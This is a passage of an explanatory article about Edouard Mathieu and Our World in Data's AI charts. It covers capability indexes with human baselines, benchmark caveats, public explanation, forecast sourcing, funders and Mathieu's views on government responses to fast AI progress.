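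The weakest part of the method is the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is not true. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The method probably also overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. The index gives Mathieu the combined measure and is updated far more often than a yearly competition would be. It doesn't measure how close AI is to something complete, because it has no end point and includes no human scores.

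### Putting people on the index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add the humans by entering groups of people into the database as if they were models. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, refitted with the new data, it got:

| People tested | When the best models passed them | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Top performer | Not yet | 4.53 |
| Committee of domain experts | Not yet | 2.97 |
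| Domain expert | 2025 | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalist | Early 2024 | 1.54 |
| Average human | Late 2022 | 0.55 |

In this version, domain experts are level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. GPT-5 is at 2.81, between a single expert and a committee. The Lab projects that models will reach the level of the top performers by October 2027.

The groups appear in a sensible order only because the Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above the experts. Researchers had tested ordinary people mainly on common-sense questions and specialists mainly on difficult science. Common-sense questions are easy for humans but were long hard for AI, so the method credited ordinary people with succeeding at "difficult" tasks. A person who can answer doctoral-level chemistry questions can almost certainly answer everyday ones too,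 but an AI model that can answer the chemistry questions may fail the everyday ones, and a single scale can't represent both patterns.

Most groups also have only two to four scores. The published scores in the "top performer" group for technical tests come from the best player of GeoBench, an image-based test, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two sets of experts scored 81% and 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond. The estimated 89.8% for MMLU appears again as a domain expert score. The target in the 2027 forecast is therefore much less certain than the date suggests.

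One reader of the Lab's post objected that AI can't really have passed the average human and the domain expert, since both still have jobs. The Lab replied that its claim covers only closed-ended technical tests, on which real experts with limited time had scored lower than leading models. Both points are right, and group names like "domain expert" make it easy to confuse test scores with the ability to do a job, as OWID's labels do.

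### OWID's newer charts

OWID has since added capability charts that don't use human performance as the zero line. One, published in May 2025, shows the length of software tasks that AI can complete (Our World in Data, 2025). At the time, the best models could do tasks that take people 20 minutes or more, with an 80% success rate. The chart measures length in human working time, which needs much less explaining than a percentage score on an unfamiliar test. OWID cautions that it's unclear how far the results generalise.

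Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) plots plain percentages from data that Epoch AI compiled. Saturation is still a problem. GPT-4 already scored 86.4% in 2023, so leading countries have had little room to pull ahead since, and the chart will tend to make other countries look closer to them than they are. OWID also notes that only some models saw example questions first.

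Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which covers the 300 problems in the benchmark's first three tiers, is the most useful addition. According to its notes, there is no partial credit, models can run Python code while they work, and OpenAI funded the benchmark. These notes are a good example of what Mathieu calls "technical text", the definitions and limits that a chart needs beside it. The FrontierMath chart is also far more current than the twelve-line chart. Our World in Data set it to update about once a month, and by June 2026 it included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

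The FrontierMath data cover only AI models, although humans have also been tested. Teams totalling about 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts collectively solved 35% of the problems they attempted, but they had only four and a half hours, and a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days.

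## How does Mathieu think AI should be explained to the public?

When Mathieu talked to Hear This Idea about introducing people to AI, he assumed that many of them knew little or nothing about it. A FrontierMath score does not help someone who has never heard of a benchmark.

Mathieu compared the explanation to a train that starts from knowing nothing about AI, ends at what people interested in AI safety know, and has to stop at every station in between. The first stop is what AI is, and the next is what it is already doing to society. He would leave AI that matches human ability, the scenarios that might follow, and what researchers think of them for later. Most people would be lost if OWID began with AI safety or with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in every area. Writers may skip stations because, after years of reading about a subject, they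 forget what it was like not to know it.

Mathieu doesn't want to talk down to anyone. OWID's readers are mostly comfortable with data and research, but not with AI. He finds journalism too imprecise for them and academic writing too focused on method, and he has trouble hiring people who can write in a style between the two.

OWID's AI page only partly follows this route. Roser's articles appeared in about the right order, with the history of AI on 6 December 2022, its effects on society nine days later, and expert forecasts in February 2023. But in November 2026 the page's introduction reached human-level AI in its second paragraph without first explaining what AI is, and the history article, the natural place to start, was below the one on forecasts.

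People interested in AI safety tend to think the dangers are serious, so a sceptic could also see the train as a gentle course of persuasion. The later stations do include different scenarios and researchers' opinions, which leaves room for disagreement. But Mathieu told Hear This Idea that repeated surveys could show whether efforts to make people more aware of AI's dangers were working, so he evidently has a view about what readers should conclude.

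### Which charts to show first

Mathieu called Epoch AI's data on FLOP and parameters extremely useful for people who already follow AI. Epoch updates it often, so these readers can see within days that a new model is ten times larger than those of six months earlier. For anyone else, such as his parents, he thought the data made "quite a terrible chart". The usual alternative is to count papers at AI conferences, which everyone understands but is a poor guide to what AI can do or how safe it is. He wanted something in between, which is why he wished for a combined measure of capability.

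Even paper counts have limits. *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) uses figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. OWID's global total is the sum of the country figures, so it leaves out any country the source doesn't cover.

Mathieu is happy to drop detail from a chart if the point stays clear. He described a chart by Roser of countries whose economies had grown while their carbon emissions fell. Roser first plotted every year, but the spikes obscured the trends, so he replaced the yearly data with two arrows per country, one rising and one falling. Mathieu also likes a rule from Edward Tufte, a writer on information design, that a chart should convey as much information as possible with as little ink as possible. He would question whether the chart needs each axis,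 tick and background, and stop when the next cut would remove information.

If a chart is difficult, someone at OWID posts three or four versions on the team's Slack and asks which ones colleagues misread. This probably catches a lot of mistakes, but OWID's staff read charts for a living, so newcomers such as Mathieu's parents would be better testers for the AI charts.

### The words beside the chart

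In the June 2023 question session, a forum user asked what keeps policymakers from making more use of data. Mathieu named "technical text" as a significant challenge. This text includes definitions, limits, links to longer articles, and the source and age of the data. He believes many of OWID's charts could mislead people without this text, and he considers it OWID's advantage over catalogues such as Statista, which often supply the numbers with little explanation.

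For example, Our World in Data explains in the notes to its chart of generative AI use that the world figure comes straight from Microsoft's report and that averaging the countries' figures won't reproduce it, partly because some countries' values are imputed from their region. Without that note, a reader who checked the average would think Our World in Data had made a mistake.

Mathieu said he kept coming across one of OWID's charts, on the emissions of different foods, in books, blogs and social media posts. A copied chart keeps its title and labels but usually loses the accompanying technical text, so the most important caveats have to go into the title, subtitle and labels. "Math problem-solving" was therefore a poor name for a test of grade-school word problems, however well the rest of the page explained it.

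### Whose forecasts to show

At almost every effective altruism conference Mathieu attends, people ask him why OWID doesn't embed forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. They suggest, for instance, putting the probability of a nuclear attack below the charts of nuclear stockpiles. He told Hear This Idea that most readers would see only "a bunch of people with usernames" making predictions without strong justifications.

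Mathieu knows that Metaculus scores its forecasters on their record, and he would want forecasts on his ideal dashboard of the world's prospects. He worries mainly that a newcomer may not be able to do much with a number alone. He said that a 35% chance of something is less useful than the reasoning that led someone to 35%.

OWID does publish projections by large institutions. Mathieu wrote an article about the UN's population figures in 2022. OWID also shows climate scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and in November 2025 Our World in Data (2025) announced that it had added the latest growth projections from the International Monetary Fund. Mathieu defended the UN figures because readers know what the UN is and because its projections rest on things one can explain, such as fertility and life expectancy. The second reason is much better than the first, since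 a forecaster's track record is evidence of accuracy but its fame is not. Mathieu thinks the respect people have for the IPCC is good overall, but that it may make others, including OWID, less willing to publish rival estimates.

Mathieu suggested that if Metaculus and the UN disagreed about the world's population in 2100, OWID could show both forecasts, along with a forecaster's long explanation of why the UN was wrong.

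The day before the interview came out, *Metaculus Launches the 'Forecasting Our World In Data' Project* (christian and EdMathieu, 2022) announced a tournament to forecast 30 of OWID's measures 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. The measures included the compute used in the largest AI training runs and investment in AI companies. Metaculus (2022) also arranged for its professional forecasters and those of a rival, Good Judgment, to answer the same ten questions so that the two could compare methods.

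In its report on the tournament, Metaculus acknowledged OWID's concern about whether predictions 30 to 100 years ahead come from extrapolation, intuition or actual calculation. Metaculus had its professional forecasters write out their reasoning. Its summary puts the population in 2122 at 8 or 9 billion, with some chance of 20 billion, while Mathieu had given the UN's figure for the end of this century as a little over 10 billion. This is close to the disagreement he was hoping for, though the dates are two decades apart. But the summary also predicts that most goods will cost almost nothing and that people will live far longer, and a newcomer would need several more steps of explanation before any of that made sense.

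In June 2023, Mathieu said some of his colleagues were enthusiastic about forecasting and others were sceptical. OWID had no plans to publish its own forecasts. He thought doing so would be risky, outside its expertise and perhaps "off-brand".

Reporting other people's forecasts is different, and OWID had already done so for AI. Mathieu commented on drafts of Roser's OWID article *AI timelines* (2023). In the main survey it covered, 356 experts said when they thought there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half gave a date before 2061. Roser also included the Metaculus forecast of 2040 for AGI and a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, and later moved the date to 2040.

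Roser gives readers reasons to doubt these dates. Experts in a technology are often bad at predicting it. Wilbur Wright said he told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for 50 years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In an earlier edition of the survey, experts who were asked when machines could do every task gave an average answer of 2061. Those who were asked when every occupation would be automated, which is logically very similar, gave 2138.

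Roser's explanation mostly fits Mathieu's view. He sets out Cotra's argument step by step, from the computation a human brain performs, to the amount needed to train a comparable AI, to the year when someone could afford it. For Metaculus, he explains why crowds of forecasters can be accurate but only links to their arguments, which Mathieu said readers needed most.

The article's age is a bigger problem, because forecasts about AI go out of date faster than almost anything else on the site. The Metaculus date moved forward by 18 years between March and July 2022 alone, yet OWID's AI page still featured the article, whose surveys and forecasts date from 2018 to 2022, in November 2026. Mathieu told Hear This Idea that he wanted OWID to be "evergreen", with a plan for updating everything it published.

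A short conditional statement may be a safer format. In May 2025, Our World in Data wrote beside its chart of AI task lengths that if progress kept pace for a few years, AI might do tasks that take people days or longer. This is also a forecast, but readers can see the trend behind it and judge for themselves whether it will continue.

### Why AI qualified as a subject

Effective altruists often compare problems by importance, tractability (how much difference extra effort would make) and neglectedness. Mathieu uses an adapted version to choose topics for OWID. A topic is important if it kills people, causes suffering or instability, or could enable progress. It is tractable if there is enough good, current data to write about it. It is neglected if others cover it badly or people are often confused about it. He uses the first two criteria to decide whether a topic belongs on OWID, and usually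 uses neglectedness to decide which topics come first.

The change to tractability helps explain why the charts on the AI page mostly show how fast the technology is growing, while the case for worrying about AI is mainly in Roser's essays. There is data on compute, investment and test scores, but not on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Mathieu said in 2022 that for most long-term risks "you can't really make a line chart of much at all", which is why much of the work on them is writing.

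In Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Mathieu compared the number of deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with how often three news outlets mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people. They don't think coverage should match deaths exactly, only that readers should know about the gap. Their method needs a true count to compare with the coverage, and nobody has one for future harm from AI, so it can't show whether news outlets exaggerate that danger or play it down.

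### What readers made of the AI pages

The AI pages had a six-figure readership, and Mathieu said that *The Economist* and others had reused Epoch's data after OWID published it. The two most shared articles were Roser's history of AI and his essay on technology over the long run. Both belong to the early part of the train journey, so their popularity is mild support for starting there.

However, views and shares don't measure whether anyone understood the charts. Mathieu accepts that they are also a crude measure of influence. He told Hear This Idea that two well-placed government officials might matter more than most of OWID's other readers, but that OWID would rarely find out. Asking the same people about AI every six months or year, as he has suggested, would test public understanding better.

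The first articles came out within about two weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT soon made part of Mathieu's starting point out of date, because far fewer readers now need to hear that AI exists. But people don't learn what a parameter is or what a benchmark measures just by using a chatbot.

### Donors and effective altruism

In the 2023 session, someone asked whether a grant to OWID from Longview, a philanthropic organisation, was connected to OWID's later article about longtermism, the view that we should care a great deal about the distant future. Mathieu replied that OWID's team plans and creates all of its content without direct input from funders. Longview gave the grant in 2020 with no conditions, and OWID spent it on developing the website. The article followed about two years later. Some other grants come with a list of things OWID must deliver, though OWID tries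 to persuade funders not to attach one.

He added, calling the point "slightly pedantic", that Longview gave the money because it thought OWID cared about humanity's long-term future, and that OWID published the article because it does care about that future. This answer is more revealing than his first, because a funder doesn't have to dictate anything if it can pick organisations that already share its interests.

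Mathieu says OWID is not an effective altruism organisation and that his colleagues' involvement ranges from having heard of the movement to being quite active in it, like him. In a post on the movement's forum, *How can we make Our World in Data more useful* (EdMathieu, 2021), he asked members to suggest missing datasets and new subjects.

Our World in Data's *How we're funded* (2024) now lists Coefficient Giving among its supporters, along with the Gates, Skip and Mohn Westlake foundations and the Wellcome Trust. More than 4,000 readers have also donated over the past couple of years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, employed Cotra when she made the forecast in Roser's article. Roser names her employer, and there is no sign that money influenced what he wrote, but the connection is relevant to readers weighing the forecast.

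Funders had a more direct say in the forecasting tournament. The FTX Future Fund paid for it. The fund was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed a month after the tournament launched. According to Metaculus, the project's funders helped choose which OWID measures to forecast. This doesn't contradict Mathieu's assurance, since the forecasts were for Metaculus's site, not OWID's.

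### What he has said about AI risk

Mathieu wrote in June 2023 that OWID was "even more convinced" than in 2022 that AI was one of the world's largest problems. He discussed the danger most fully in the Hear This Idea interview, while drawing lessons from COVID-19. The world had taken from late December to early April to react to the virus, but he thought that even a slow AGI "take-off", in which AI rapidly becomes far more powerful, might leave only a few weeks to respond.

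Mathieu said governments had no idea what they would do, and he didn't think effective altruists had discussed it enough either. He wanted people to debate in advance whether a government should shut the system down or take over the company by law, so that a parliament wouldn't spend the crucial days arguing about whether it could force a company to act. He also liked the idea of a way to convene countries immediately, similar to the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, though he wasn't sure what they would agree on.

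All else being equal, Mathieu would prefer governments to overreact slightly. In 2009 France spent almost a billion euros on vaccines against H1N1 flu, and the flu season turned out to be nearly normal. People mocked the health minister for years, which Mathieu thinks was unfair because the decision was sensible given what was known. Overreacting to AI could do more than waste money, because a government that can seize a company on a false alarm could abuse that power. Luca Righetti, who interviewed Mathieu, raised this worry, and Mathieu took it as another reason to have the debate early.

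Mathieu doesn't appear to have publicly given a date for human-level AI or a probability of catastrophe. He also doesn't seem to have made a later statement on AI risk, though he may have said more on social media. On his website, he says he has pledged 10% of his income to charity for life. He splits it between cash transfers to very poor families and GiveWell's recommended health charities, and none of it funds work on AI.
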